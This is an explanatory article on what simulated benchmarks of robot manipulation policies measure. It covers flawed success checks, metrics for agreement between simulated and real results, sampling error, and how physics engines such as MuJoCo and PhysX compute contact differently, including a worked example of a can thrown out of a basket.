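# When physics simulators disagree: what simulated evaluations of robot policies measure

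## What a simulated evaluation of a robot policy consists of

A robot policy is the program, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's observations into actions. Much of the current work concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Researchers can test a policy by running it on a physical robot and counting how often it completes the task. This is slow because someone has to reset the table after every attempt, and two laboratories rarely match each other's lighting and camera positions. Researchers therefore make many comparisons in simulation. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, counted 79 papers in March 2026 alone that reported results on one simulated benchmark, LIBERO.

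Every simulated benchmark depends on a physics engine, the software that computes how bodies move and what happens when they touch. A simulator combines the engine with rendering, controllers, and models of the robot and objects. A benchmark adds a fixed set of tasks, starting states and success checks. Engines compute contact by different rules, so the same scene and commands can lead to different motion in different engines. How much this matters depends on what goes into the policy's score and what the reader takes the score to mean.

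### One episode from start to finish

An episode is one attempt at a task. It begins with a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in the scene. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores each task in a configuration file that lists the objects, the range of starting positions and the conditions for success. At each reset, the simulator uses the seed to choose object poses, clutter, lighting and background textures, so another laboratory can reproduce the scene.

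RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, adds a filter. Before the policy gets a seed, a scripted expert that knows the true object positions attempts the task, and the benchmark skips the seed if the expert fails. The reported success rate therefore covers only scenes that the expert can solve in that engine, and a different engine could admit a different set. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 seeds that RoboTwin had skipped because the expert failed on one task, placing a can in a basket.

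Next the simulator renders camera images, and the policy outputs an action in response. In the benchmark *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), an action consists of a translation (three numbers), a rotation (six numbers) and a command to open or close the gripper.

A controller converts the action into motor effort, typically by pulling the arm toward its target like a damped spring, and somebody has to choose the spring's stiffness and damping. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) treated this choice as one of the two main obstacles in building SIMPLER, a set of simulated counterparts to two common real robot setups. The other was how the scene looks. They took action sequences recorded on the real robots and replayed them in the simulator without letting a policy react. They then measured how far the simulated gripper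 strayed from the recorded path and searched for the stiffness and damping that minimized this deviation.

The physics engine then advances the scene in time steps of 4 milliseconds in RoboTwin and 2 milliseconds in LIBERO and RoboCasa. A single policy action spans tens of these steps. At each step, the engine finds the bodies that touch, computes the forces between them and updates positions and speeds. A violent contact can be over within one step, between two camera images, so neither the policy nor a person watching the video sees what set an object moving. After the last step of an action, the policy gets new images and chooses its next action. Roboticists call this a closed-loop run. In a replay, the simulator instead repeats recorded actions regardless of what happens in the scene.

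The loop stops at the first simulator state that passes a success check, or when the policy reaches its limit on actions. The check is a short hand-written function of the simulator's state, and it can be crude. For a RoboTwin task that asks the robot to place an object on a stand, the function tests whether the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and whether both grippers have received the command to open. It doesn't test the object's height or its contact with the stand. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the robot hold a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand and issue the open command. The benchmark recorded a success one physics step later, while the mouse was still between the gripper's fingers.

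Song and colleagues searched 142 tasks in three benchmarks for flaws of this sort and confirmed 61. Forty of them cause a robot to pass when it has not followed the instruction, and 21 cause a robot to fail when it has. When they repaired the checks and rescored the same episodes, the verdict changed on up to 9.1 percent of a policy's episodes. The policies' ranking stayed the same on all three benchmarks, but on RoboDojo the gap between the two best policies shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9.

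A benchmark repeats all this many times and reports the share of episodes that passed. *DeepInsight II* (2026) describes a full LIBERO run as four suites of ten tasks with 50 episodes per task, or 2,000 episodes in total. RoboDojo runs 50 episodes on each of 42 tasks and averages over five groups of tasks, so that a group with many tasks does not dominate the score.

Most benchmarks in this literature run on one of two physics engines, MuJoCo or NVIDIA's PhysX. PhysX usually comes inside a larger package, either SAPIEN or NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. The robot-learning framework Isaac Lab runs on Isaac Sim.

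| Benchmark | What the tasks involve | Simulator | Physics engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | One arm, four suites of ten tasks | robosuite | MuJoCo |
| RoboCasa | Household tasks in kitchens | robosuite | MuJoCo |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Two arms, 50 tasks | SAPIEN | PhysX |
| SIMPLER | Counterparts of two real robot setups | SAPIEN | PhysX |
| RoboDojo | Two arms, 42 tasks | Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab | PhysX |
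| H2RBench | Policies that learn from human videos | Isaac Lab | PhysX |

Roboticists also use the engines Bullet and Drake, though none of the benchmarks in the table runs on either. Each benchmark uses one engine, and leaderboards seldom include results for the same policy on the same tasks in two engines. Readers therefore can't tell from nearly all published scores how much the engine affected the result.

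### Three readings of a score

The narrowest reading of a 90 percent score is competence in this simulator, meaning that the policy passes the check nine times in ten on these tasks, in this engine, with starting states drawn in this way. Evidence from the simulator alone can support that reading, given enough episodes, a check that matches the instruction, and some assurance that the outcomes are not artifacts of the engine.

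Benchmark scores measure something narrower than people tend to assume. Jiang and colleagues trained a small network with no language encoder, which looked up each LIBERO task by an index number, and it scored 99.0 percent on one of the four suites. A score can also hold steady on new draws from a narrow distribution without showing how well the policy would do on a slightly wider one. When they drew fresh starting states from LIBERO's own generator, the scores of three policies moved by less than a percentage point. But when they moved the blocks in another benchmark, CALVIN, to other positions within the range that the training data covers, one policy, X-VLA, dropped from an average of 4.17 completed tasks in a chain of five to 3.14.

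Many readers will take the 90 percent as an estimate of how often the policy would succeed on a real robot. That rate is defined only relative to some set of real situations. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines it as a mean over a distribution of real environments, to be estimated with a confidence interval. Supporting this reading requires trials on a physical robot, in scenes that correspond to the simulated ones. Not every benchmark that includes real-robot tasks provides such trials. RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, but Chen and colleagues deliberately did not pair them. In *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025) suggest comparing success rates in matched scenes. They also ask how probable it is, given the simulated rate, that the real rate exceeds some threshold, which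 is closer to what someone deploying a robot wants to know.

Ranking policies is a more modest goal. Li and colleagues built SIMPLER for this purpose. They wanted a policy that does better than another on the real robot to also do better in simulation, so that a developer can tell whether a change was an improvement. They said they were not aiming for a one-to-one reproduction of real behaviour. The evidence comes from running several policies both in simulation and on the real robot. The simulated success rates may be far too low or too high as long as the policies rank in the same order.

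A simulation can be accurate on one measure and inaccurate on another. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video-generating model in place of the physics engine. The simulation ranked eight variants of a policy accurately but predicted success rates below the real ones. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark, reports 30 simulated and 30 real episodes for each of twelve combinations of policy and setting. Simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.91, but rates of safety violations correlated at 0.09, effectively none. The simulation would have helped a developer choose among those policies by success rate, but a safety assessor would have learned almost nothing from it about how often violations occur.

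### How to measure agreement with reality

Four measures are common in comparisons of simulated and real results. Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, $S_i$ is its simulated success rate, and $N$ is the number of policies.

The Pearson correlation $r$ measures how closely the pairs of rates fall on a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)(R_i - \bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}}$$

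The Pearson correlation $r$ runs from −1 to 1. Li and colleagues identify two problems with it. A simulator that ranks every policy correctly still gets an $r$ below 1 if the relation between simulated and real performance is curved, and small amounts of noise in the real trials can change $r$ a lot when the policies are about equally good.

The Spearman rank correlation is the same formula applied to ranks instead of rates. Without ties it reduces to $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (N(N^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between a policy's two ranks. Using ranks removes the effect of curvature, but it also discards margins, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the correlation by the same amount whether one point separates them or forty.

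Li and colleagues introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to bring the margins back:

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when simulation and reality disagree about which of two policies is worse, and 0 otherwise. Each policy's penalty is the largest gap in real performance between it and any policy that the simulator ranked it against incorrectly. MMRV is the average of these penalties, and 0 is the best possible score.

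Mean absolute error, the average of $|S_i - R_i|$, is the simplest of the four metrics and the only one that measures how far the simulated rates are from the real ones.

An invented example with three policies shows how differently the measures can judge one simulator:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Absolute error | Largest rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 0.10 |
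| B | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 0.10 |
| C | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 0 |

Pearson's $r$ is about 0.94, which most readers would call excellent. Spearman is only 0.5 because the simulator swaps A and B. MMRV is small, about 0.07, because A and B differ by only ten points in the real evaluation. The mean absolute error is 15 points. These results would help someone avoid policy C, but would lead someone looking for the best policy to choose the wrong one. They also overstate C's failure rate, which is 90 percent in simulation and 70 percent in reality.

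If the simulator instead halves every real rate, giving 35, 30 and 15 percent, the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both exactly 1 and MMRV is 0, but the mean absolute error grows to about 27 points. The first three measures can therefore be good even when the simulated rates are badly wrong.

MMRV has its own weakness because it depends on how far apart the policies' real success rates are. If five policies have real rates of 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54 percent and a simulator completely reverses their order, the MMRV is 0.032. Published values that count as strong agreement are of similar size. For example, *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.018, with a mean Pearson correlation of 0.911, over seven tasks and five types of policy. The high correlation makes a scrambled order unlikely there, but an MMRV is hard to interpret without the spread of the real rates.

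The meaning of a correlation also depends on what each point represents. Xiao and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.89, a Spearman correlation of 0.85 and an MMRV of 0.06, where each point is a combination of training method and task. Some of that agreement presumably arises because the same tasks are easy in simulation and on the real robot, which would be true even if the simulated results did not distinguish between methods. They also used each method to train one policy for the simulator and another for the robot, so the figures apply to methods rather than individual policies.

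### Sampling error

A measured success rate has sampling error because it comes from a finite number of episodes. If the true rate is $p$ and the $n$ episodes are independent, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 90 percent over 100 episodes, that is 3 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 points either way. If one policy scores 90 percent and another scores 89, each over 100 separate episodes, the difference has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so the result does not show which policy is better. Running both policies on the same 100 seeds does not change this, because one still succeeded in only one more episode than the other.

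Many evaluations are smaller than this. *RoboLab* (2026) uses ten episodes per task, which leaves an interval of roughly 30 points either way for a policy that succeeds about half the time, so it advises against reading much into results on single tasks. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that telling a policy with a 60 percent success rate from one with a 70 percent rate takes about 356 independent trials of each, at the conventional 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. Pairing trials helps with larger gaps, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) puts the requirement for a twenty-point difference at 57 matched pairs. The same survey quotes a robotics team at the Toyota Research Institute as warning that "there is significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

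Jiang and colleagues checked whether claims of a new record were statistically significant. Using only the published averages, they could prove significance for 19.8 percent of the claims on LIBERO and 73.7 percent of those on RoboTwin 2.0. Some of the remaining claims may well be sound, but most papers do not publish the episode-by-episode outcomes needed to check them.

In simulation, sampling error is easy to reduce by running more episodes, although rare failures need many more episodes and somewhat different statistics. But extra episodes only give a more precise estimate of the policy's success rate in that simulator. After a million episodes, the sampling error would be negligible, but any error due to the engine, the controller or the success check would be as large as before.

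Correlations over a handful of policies are also uncertain because there are so few possible orderings. Five policies can be ordered in 120 ways. One matches the real order exactly, and four differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, which gives a Spearman of 0.9. A simulator that ordered policies at random would reach 0.9 or more in 5 cases out of 120, or 4.2 percent. Three more orderings give 0.8, so the chance of reaching 0.8 or more is 6.7 percent. With five policies, then, only a Spearman of 0.9 or higher is significant at the one-sided 5 percent level. With three policies no result can be significant, since a random order is exactly right one time in six.

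*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulated benchmarks with a real robot using five policies, under up to four kinds of change to the scene or instruction. Its eleven Spearman coefficients range from 0 to 1, and two reach 0.9. Each real success rate is based on five attempts at each of nine tasks, so its standard error is around 7 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time. Noise of that size can change how closely matched policies rank on the real robot, and a low coefficient may then result from too few robot trials as easily as from a poor simulator.

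## Why physics engines compute different motion from the same scene

A robot that touches nothing is easy to simulate, because fast, well-established algorithms compute the motion of jointed rigid bodies. Contact is harder, because the standard laws of rigid contact lead to equations that nobody knows how to solve both quickly and reliably. Every engine therefore solves an easier problem, but developers have chosen different ones, and each introduces its own errors. Users then choose settings such as the time step, which also change the motion.

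### The laws of rigid contact

Over one time step of length $\Delta t$, Newton's second law for everything in the scene reads

$$M\,(v^{+}-v) = (\tau - b)\,\Delta t + J^{\top}\lambda$$

Here $v$ and $v^{+}$ are the velocities of all joints and free bodies at the start and end of the step. $M$ contains the masses and inertias, $\tau$ the motor forces, and $b$ gravity and the effects of rotation. The vector $\lambda$ lists the contact impulses (force multiplied by time), and $J^{\top}$ converts an impulse at a contact point into its effect on the joints and bodies. Only $\lambda$ and $v^{+}$ are unknown at the start of the step, and finding them requires the laws of contact.

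At each contact point, the relative velocity of the two surfaces has a normal part $c_N$, positive when they separate, and a sliding part $c_T$. The impulse splits in the same way into $\lambda_N$ and $\lambda_T$. For surfaces that touch, the Signorini condition requires

$$\lambda_N \ge 0,\qquad c_N \ge 0,\qquad \lambda_N\,c_N = 0$$

The surfaces can push each other but never pull, they do not move into each other, and they stop pushing as soon as they separate.

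Coulomb's law limits the friction impulse $\lambda_T$ to at most the normal impulse $\lambda_N$ times the friction coefficient $\mu$, so $\|\lambda_T\| \le \mu\lambda_N$. Drawn as arrows from the contact point, the permitted impulses fill a round cone around the normal. The maximum dissipation principle adds that friction on a sliding contact removes energy as fast as this limit allows. Friction therefore points directly against the sliding velocity $c_T$ and has the largest magnitude the cone allows, $\lambda_T = -\mu\lambda_N\, c_T/\|c_T\|$.

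These rules leave three possibilities for each contact. The surfaces separate and the impulse is zero, they stick and the impulse lies anywhere in the cone, or they slide and the impulse lies on the cone's surface. The engine cannot determine the case in advance, because it depends on the velocity at the end of the step, which depends on the impulse. It also cannot solve each contact independently, since a push at one corner of a box changes the velocity at the other three. A box resting on four corners has 81 combinations of cases, and a scene with twenty contacts has about 3.5 billion.

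Mathematicians call a condition such as $\lambda_N c_N = 0$, in which one of two nonnegative quantities must be zero, a complementarity condition. All the rules together form a nonlinear complementarity problem:

$$\lambda \in K_\mu,\qquad \tilde c \in K_\mu^{*},\qquad \lambda^{\top}\tilde c = 0,\qquad \text{where } \tilde c = c + \mu\|c_T\|\,n$$

$K_\mu$ is the friction cone, $n$ is the contact normal, and $K_\mu^{*}$ is the set of vectors that make at most a right angle with every vector in the cone. The added term $\mu\|c_T\|\,n$ makes the problem nonconvex and therefore difficult to solve. A solver that keeps improving its answer would reach the best one on a convex problem, but here it can stall or fail. Kurtz and Castro (2025) point out in *CENIC* that such problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

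A rigid rod sliding on rough ground can reach positions in which no finite force satisfies the laws of motion, contact and friction. This is called Painlevé's paradox. Engines can avoid it by solving for impulses over a time step, because an impulse can change a velocity abruptly.

Many other cases have infinitely many solutions. The legs of a four-legged table can share its weight in different ways, and the friction forces on its feet can also push against each other and cancel. The table stays still in every case, but a simulated force sensor under one foot would give different readings. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) calls these cancelling components internal forces. Their size depends on the solver rather than on anything in the scene.

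### What each engine gives up

Le Lidec and colleagues sort the engines by which of the three laws each one satisfies. Roboticists use RaiSim, in the last row of the table, mainly for legged robots. ODE is the older Open Dynamics Engine.

| Engines | Simplification | Laws it breaks | Visible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODE, Bullet, PhysX | A pyramid replaces the friction cone | Coulomb, maximum dissipation | Friction depends on direction, so sliding objects veer |
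| MuJoCo | A convex problem with softened contacts | Signorini | Objects sink under load, creep, and hover while they slide |
| Drake | A convex problem with springy contacts | Signorini | Small overlap, and hovering in one version |
| RaiSim | Special treatment of sliding contacts | Maximum dissipation | Sliding objects lose too little energy |

ODE and Bullet replace the round friction cone with a pyramid, typically four-sided. This turns the problem into a linear complementarity problem, for which good methods exist. But with four sides, friction can be up to 41 percent stronger along the pyramid's corners than along its faces. The maximum dissipation principle makes this worse by pushing the friction force toward the corners. As a result, a box sliding across a floor can curve to one side for no physical reason. Adding sides reduces the error but increases computation time.

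Both engines offer exact methods for the linear problem, but by default they use an iterative solver called projected Gauss-Seidel. For each contact in turn, it computes the impulse that would satisfy the rules there if all the other impulses stayed fixed, then clips the result to the permitted range. After enough sweeps through the contacts, the impulses usually settle. The engine can stop at any time, so a scene runs at a predictable speed, but the impulses may still be wrong when it stops.

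PhysX also uses a pyramid and sweeps through the contacts. Its current scheme, Temporal Gauss-Seidel, divides the time step into smaller substeps and advances one substep per sweep, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*. PhysX treats contact as hard, so when it detects that two bodies overlap, it tries to separate them within a single step. This can throw a light object across the room, as the worked example below shows.

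MuJoCo instead drops the term $\mu\|c_T\|\,n$ from the full problem, which makes it convex, so an algorithm with guaranteed convergence can solve it. But without that term, the condition $\lambda^{\top}c = 0$ becomes $c_N = \mu\|c_T\|$ when an object slides, so the object also rises. It rises until the gap below it reaches $\Delta t\,\mu\,\|c_T\|$ and then glides at that height, with the floor still pushing on it from a distance. For a box that slides at 1 metre per second with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a 2 ms time step, the gap is 1 mm. Le Lidec and colleagues regard it as an open question whether gaps of this size matter for robotics.

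As the formula suggests, a smaller time step can eliminate the gliding when contacts are perfectly hard, but Kurtz and Castro note that MuJoCo's contacts are not hard. In softened versions of the convex problem, the gap also grows with the contact's damping and remains no matter how small the time step is.

MuJoCo adds a small compliance to each contact, so objects pressed together come to rest with some overlap. Le Lidec and colleagues criticise MuJoCo for setting this compliance to a small fraction of a quantity that measures how easily the touching bodies move, rather than basing it on a material property. This choice makes the contact problem easier to solve and its solution unique. But it also makes heavy and light objects rest at the same depth of overlap, because a heavy object presses harder on a contact that is proportionally stiffer. The compliance also acts sideways, which affects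 friction. Real dry friction can hold an object completely still, but MuJoCo's friction needs a little motion to produce any force, so a grasped object can creep out of a gripper.

Drake also solves a convex problem but models contact with springs that have physical stiffness. In the simplest form of this model, the normal force is the stiffness multiplied by the overlap. A contact with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre under a load of 10 newtons overlaps by 0.1 mm. A second form, hydroelastic contact, computes pressure over a patch of surface. Drake's earlier convex solver, SAP, has the same gliding error as MuJoCo. A later version computes friction from the normal force at the start of the step, which removes the gliding.

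Friction in this later version is smooth, as in MuJoCo, but very tightly so:

$$f_T = -\mu\,\frac{c_T}{\sqrt{\|c_T\|^2+v_s^2}}\,f_N$$

The friction force reaches its full Coulomb value only when the sliding speed is well above $v_s$. If holding a box still on a slope would take half the available friction, the box slides at $0.58\,v_s$. Kurtz and Castro use a $v_s$ of 0.1 mm per second, so the box creeps about 3.5 mm in a minute. Some engineering packages use values a hundred or a thousand times larger.

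RaiSim corrects the gliding more directly. For sliding contacts, it allows only impulses that leave the normal velocity at zero, which restores the Signorini condition. But the resulting friction no longer points exactly against the motion, and objects slide faster than they should. RaiSim also has to predict whether each contact will stick, slide or separate before it computes the velocities, and a wrong prediction can prevent the solver from converging.

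Developers are still adding simplifications. Borse, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ComFree-Sim*, compute every contact impulse directly from a formula, without iterating. Their engine predicts where the bodies would move without contact, measures how far that motion would violate the contact rules, and applies a spring and damper force in proportion. It calculates each contact separately, so graphics processors can handle thousands at once. They compared it with MuJoCo Warp, the graphics-processor version of MuJoCo, by dropping stacks of small blocks, balls and cylinders onto a box, using the same collision detection and time integration in both engines. The mean overlap was 1.7 mm in MuJoCo Warp and 0.9 to 3.9 mm in ComFree-Sim, where it depended on the stiffness and damping they chose.

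One can therefore infer little about an engine from a low overlap without knowing its settings. In simulations with a 1 ms time step, Kurtz and Castro dropped an unpowered model of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robot onto the ground. It sank up to 31 mm in MuJoCo with default settings, and 6.4 mm in their own engine. The difference is large enough to affect a simulated foot or fingertip, but it partly reflects MuJoCo's default stiffness, which a user could raise.

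### The competing solvers on one code base

Physics engines differ in how they detect collisions and integrate motion as well as in how they solve for contact forces, so comparing whole engines does not show which part causes a difference. Le Lidec and colleagues therefore rewrote the competing contact solvers in a single C++ program, with shared code for collision detection and robot dynamics. RaiSim's source code is closed, so they rebuilt its solver from the published description. Their results apply to the solver methods, and the engines themselves may behave somewhat differently. For instance, their version of Drake's solver uses a simpler search procedure than the original.

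The basic test is a cube sliding on a plane. With the friction pyramid, the cube drifted off its straight path. With the convex problem that MuJoCo and Drake use, it bounced. The maximum dissipation principle fixes how much energy friction removes, so the test also compared the cube's energy with an exact formula. The convex problem departed clearly from the formula, and RaiSim's method came closer but removed too little energy. Only the full nonlinear problem matched the formula well.

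The full problem is still not the best choice everywhere, because a solver may fail to solve it. With a 1,000 kg cube resting on a 1 g cube, all the solvers that work contact by contact reached their limit of 10,000 iterations without an answer, including the one for the full problem. Methods that treat all the contacts together found a solution. Less extreme mass differences are common in manipulation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* argues that a robot hand holding a light object is one of the hardest cases for a solver, since the hand is much heavier than the object and touches it at many points, all close to slipping.

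Another test applied a sideways push to a standing model of Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, while varying the compliance of its feet. Sideways compliance made the feet oscillate where dry friction should have held them still. But it also removed the internal forces, which helps explain why developers accept it.

The time step affected the methods unequally. The researchers dragged a cube across a plane with a steadily growing force and compared each solver's results with its own result at a step of 0.01 ms. The convex method's results changed most as the step grew, because longer steps made the cube hover higher. Results for the full problem and RaiSim's method changed little. Two engines that agree at a very short step can therefore disagree at the steps people use.

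The last experiment tested the solvers with a walking controller, which repeatedly planned ahead and corrected errors to move Solo-12 forward at a target speed. On flat ground with high friction ($\mu = 0.9$), the choice of solver hardly affected the robot's speed, because the feet mostly stuck and the methods differ mainly when contacts slide. On bumpy ground with a roughness of 10 cm and low friction ($\mu = 0.3$), the speeds under RaiSim's method and the convex method soon diverged from the speed under the full problem. Even the solver for the full problem sometimes reached its iteration limit there.

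This is good evidence that contact simplifications can change how a robot performs a task, and that feedback does not always correct for them. The comparison had no physical robot, so we cannot tell which simulated walk a real Solo-12 would have matched, and it covered only one controller on two terrains. The contrast between the terrains is still useful for interpreting manipulation benchmarks, because the engines' results can differ more when objects slide or jam than when every contact sticks.

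### Settings that change the motion

An engine's name does not fix the motion either, because users can change how it handles contact.

The time step has the widest effect. An engine that checks for contact only between steps can find one body already inside another. At 1 metre per second, a body moves 4 mm in a 4 ms step, which is more than the thickness of many container walls, so a thin object can pass through the wall. Strong forces make this worse. When Kurtz and Castro simulated a suction gripper with a fixed step of 10 ms, the suction pulled the box through the gripper. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a test by Erez and colleagues, who closed a simulated hand around a capsule in several engines and looked for the longest step at which the hand still held it. That step varied between engines by a factor of 500, from milliseconds down to tens of microseconds. The test used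 only simple shapes, and Erez and colleagues also developed MuJoCo, one of the engines tested.

The iteration count determines how closely an iterative solver satisfies its contact rules. PhysX has separate counts for positions and velocities. Too few iterations leave some overlap or slipping, especially when heavy objects rest on light ones. More iterations take longer to compute and can make the solver push deeply overlapping objects apart more violently.

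Some engines let users choose the friction cone. MuJoCo offers a pyramid or a round cone, so two MuJoCo simulations of the same scene can differ in whether friction depends on direction.

MuJoCo users can also set how soft a contact is. One setting is the time constant with which the engine removes an overlap, 20 ms by default. Others control how strongly the engine enforces a contact as the overlap grows. By default, this strength rises from 0.9 to 0.95 over the first millimetre, on a scale where 1 would be perfectly hard. In Borse and colleagues' formula, which borrows MuJoCo's scale, that increase roughly doubles the stiffness. Bullet has a comparable setting, the target fraction of an overlap to correct in each step.

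The contact offset determines how close two shapes must be before an engine treats them as a candidate pair for contact. RoboTwin's simulator gives every shape an offset of 10 mm, so two shapes become a candidate pair when they are 20 mm apart. This lets the solver respond before the shapes collide, but it also creates more candidate pairs, and collision detection can fail on each one. Zhou and colleagues replayed 37 RoboTwin episodes in which the engine had thrown a can out of its basket. When they reduced the offset to 1 mm shortly before the first ejection, the can was still thrown out in only four of the 37.

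Finally, developers choose the shapes that the engine uses for contact, and these usually differ from the shapes in the camera image. The usual algorithms for detecting collisions work on convex shapes, which have no hollows. If a developer wraps a bowl in a single convex shape, the engine treats the bowl as solid, and objects rest across the top instead of falling in. Developers usually solve this by dividing the bowl into many convex pieces. RoboTwin's can has 22 pieces and its basket has 54. Two simulations can show the same basket on screen but use different shapes for contact. PhysX 5 can also handle some hollow shapes directly, which PhysX 4 cannot.

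Papers often omit these choices. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found no paper that introduced an engine and stated its default time step. The simulator's name also no longer always identifies the engine. Isaac Lab can now run either PhysX or the newer engine Newton, which offers several contact solvers, including one based on MuJoCo Warp. Two papers that report results "in Isaac Lab" may therefore have used engines with different contact errors.

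### What happens to an overlap of 21.5 mm

An engine that finds two bodies inside each other must separate them, and the speed of separation depends on how long it takes. If a body has to move a distance $d$ in time $T$, it needs a speed of about $d/T$. In the RoboTwin task of placing a can in a basket, Zhou and colleagues recorded a median overlap of 21.5 mm at the moment the engine threw the can. Removing that overlap within one 4 ms step takes a speed of

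$$\frac{0.0215\ \text{m}}{0.004\ \text{s}} \approx 5.4\ \text{m/s}$$

The recorded change in the can's velocity was 4.36 m/s, close to this estimate. A can that leaves straight upward at 5.4 m/s rises almost 1.5 metres. If the engine spreads the same correction over 38.6 ms, which is typical of MuJoCo's default contacts, the can leaves at only 0.56 m/s, rises less than 2 cm, and would probably stay in the basket.

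To isolate the effect, Zhou and colleagues removed the robot from the scene and placed the can in the basket at 300 positions near the recorded one. They then let PhysX and MuJoCo separate the can from the basket, using the same collision shapes, masses and 4 ms time step in both engines. They counted the can as thrown if it reached at least 1 m/s and moved at least 4 cm.

| Engine and setting | Can thrown | Exit speed | Time to remove the overlap |
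|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 2.6 ms |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 3.3 ms |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 1.4 ms |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 169 ms |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 38.6 ms |
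| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 10.6 ms |

The most important setting in PhysX is the cap on how fast it separates overlapping bodies. Increasing the number of solver iterations nearly doubled the exit speed. MuJoCo separates the bodies gently here mainly because of its default time constant. With a shorter time constant, it threw the can in 42 percent of positions.

MuJoCo pushes objects out more slowly than PhysX at some depths and faster at others. Zhou and colleagues also pushed the can straight down into the basket's floor. From a depth of 10 mm, it came out at 0.04 m/s in PhysX and 0.24 m/s in MuJoCo. From 20 mm, it came out at 4.20 m/s in PhysX and 1.05 m/s in MuJoCo. With its default settings, Bullet behaved much like MuJoCo, pushing the can out at 1.02 m/s from 20 mm, but the speed reached 10.22 m/s when they raised Bullet's correction fraction to 0.8. A developer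 could make any of these engines push the can out quickly or slowly by choosing the depth and the settings.

Unlike the overlaps in this test, most of those in the RoboTwin episodes were not real. In the 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the two convex pieces that PhysX reported as overlapping were typically 15 mm apart when the step began. The error arose in collision detection, where PhysX 5.3.1 uses triangles to calculate the distance between two shapes and discards a triangle as degenerate if its size falls below a fixed threshold. The small pieces of a thin basket wall can produce triangles under that threshold, which makes the calculation stop early and the engine report a deep overlap where there is a gap. PhysX 5.4.0 uses a much lower threshold, which removed the false contacts in the researchers' tests. The same scene can therefore move differently in two versions of one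 engine, even with the same contact laws and user settings.

### Adjusting the time step automatically

The time step is the setting a user is least likely to get right in advance. A simulator can take long steps while a robot arm moves through the air but needs very short ones when a spoon hits a wire rack, and a fixed step has to suit both. Engineers who simulate vehicles and machinery have long used error-controlled integration, in which the program chooses the step as it runs. Roboticists have mostly avoided it because stiff contacts force the usual methods to take tiny steps.

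Kurtz and Castro designed CENIC to make error control fast enough for robotics. It uses Drake's later convex contact method, which can solve for the contact forces at any step length. For each step, CENIC computes the motion twice, once in a single step of length $\Delta t$ and once in two steps of half that length. The difference between the two results, $e$, is an estimate of the error. If $e$ is within the user's tolerance $\varepsilon$, CENIC keeps the result from the two half-steps. Otherwise it tries again with a shorter step. It chooses the new length by the rule

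$$\Delta t_{\text{new}} = \Delta t\,\sqrt{\varepsilon/e}$$

so an error four times too large halves the step. (The program also applies a safety factor and limits how fast the step can grow.) CENIC measures the error in positions only. Velocities jump at every impact, and a check on velocities would force very short steps around each one.

Each step CENIC attempts requires solving the contact problem three times and running collision detection twice, while a fixed step requires doing each once. CENIC can make up for this extra computation by taking longer steps when little is happening. To test the method, Kurtz and Castro recorded a person remotely controlling a two-armed robot as it dropped a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a thin-walled bin and then emptied the bin onto a wire dish rack. They replayed the robot's recorded movements in simulation and looked for obvious errors, such as objects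 rattling or passing through the wires.

| Method | Speed relative to real time | Obvious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step, 10 ms | 180% | Yes |
| Fixed step, 2 ms | 43% | Yes |
| Fixed step, 1 ms | 21% | No |
| CENIC, tolerance 0.01 | 463% | Yes |
| CENIC, tolerance 0.001 | 342% | No |

Among the runs without obvious errors, CENIC was about 16 times faster than the fixed step. This comparison favours CENIC because the recording includes quiet stretches, and CENIC would take long steps less often in a scene with constant collisions. In a test that dropped twenty hard objects into a box, CENIC took about 0.6 seconds of computing time at the same tolerance. A fixed step of 10 ms took about 0.26 seconds, but it did not have to meet any accuracy target.

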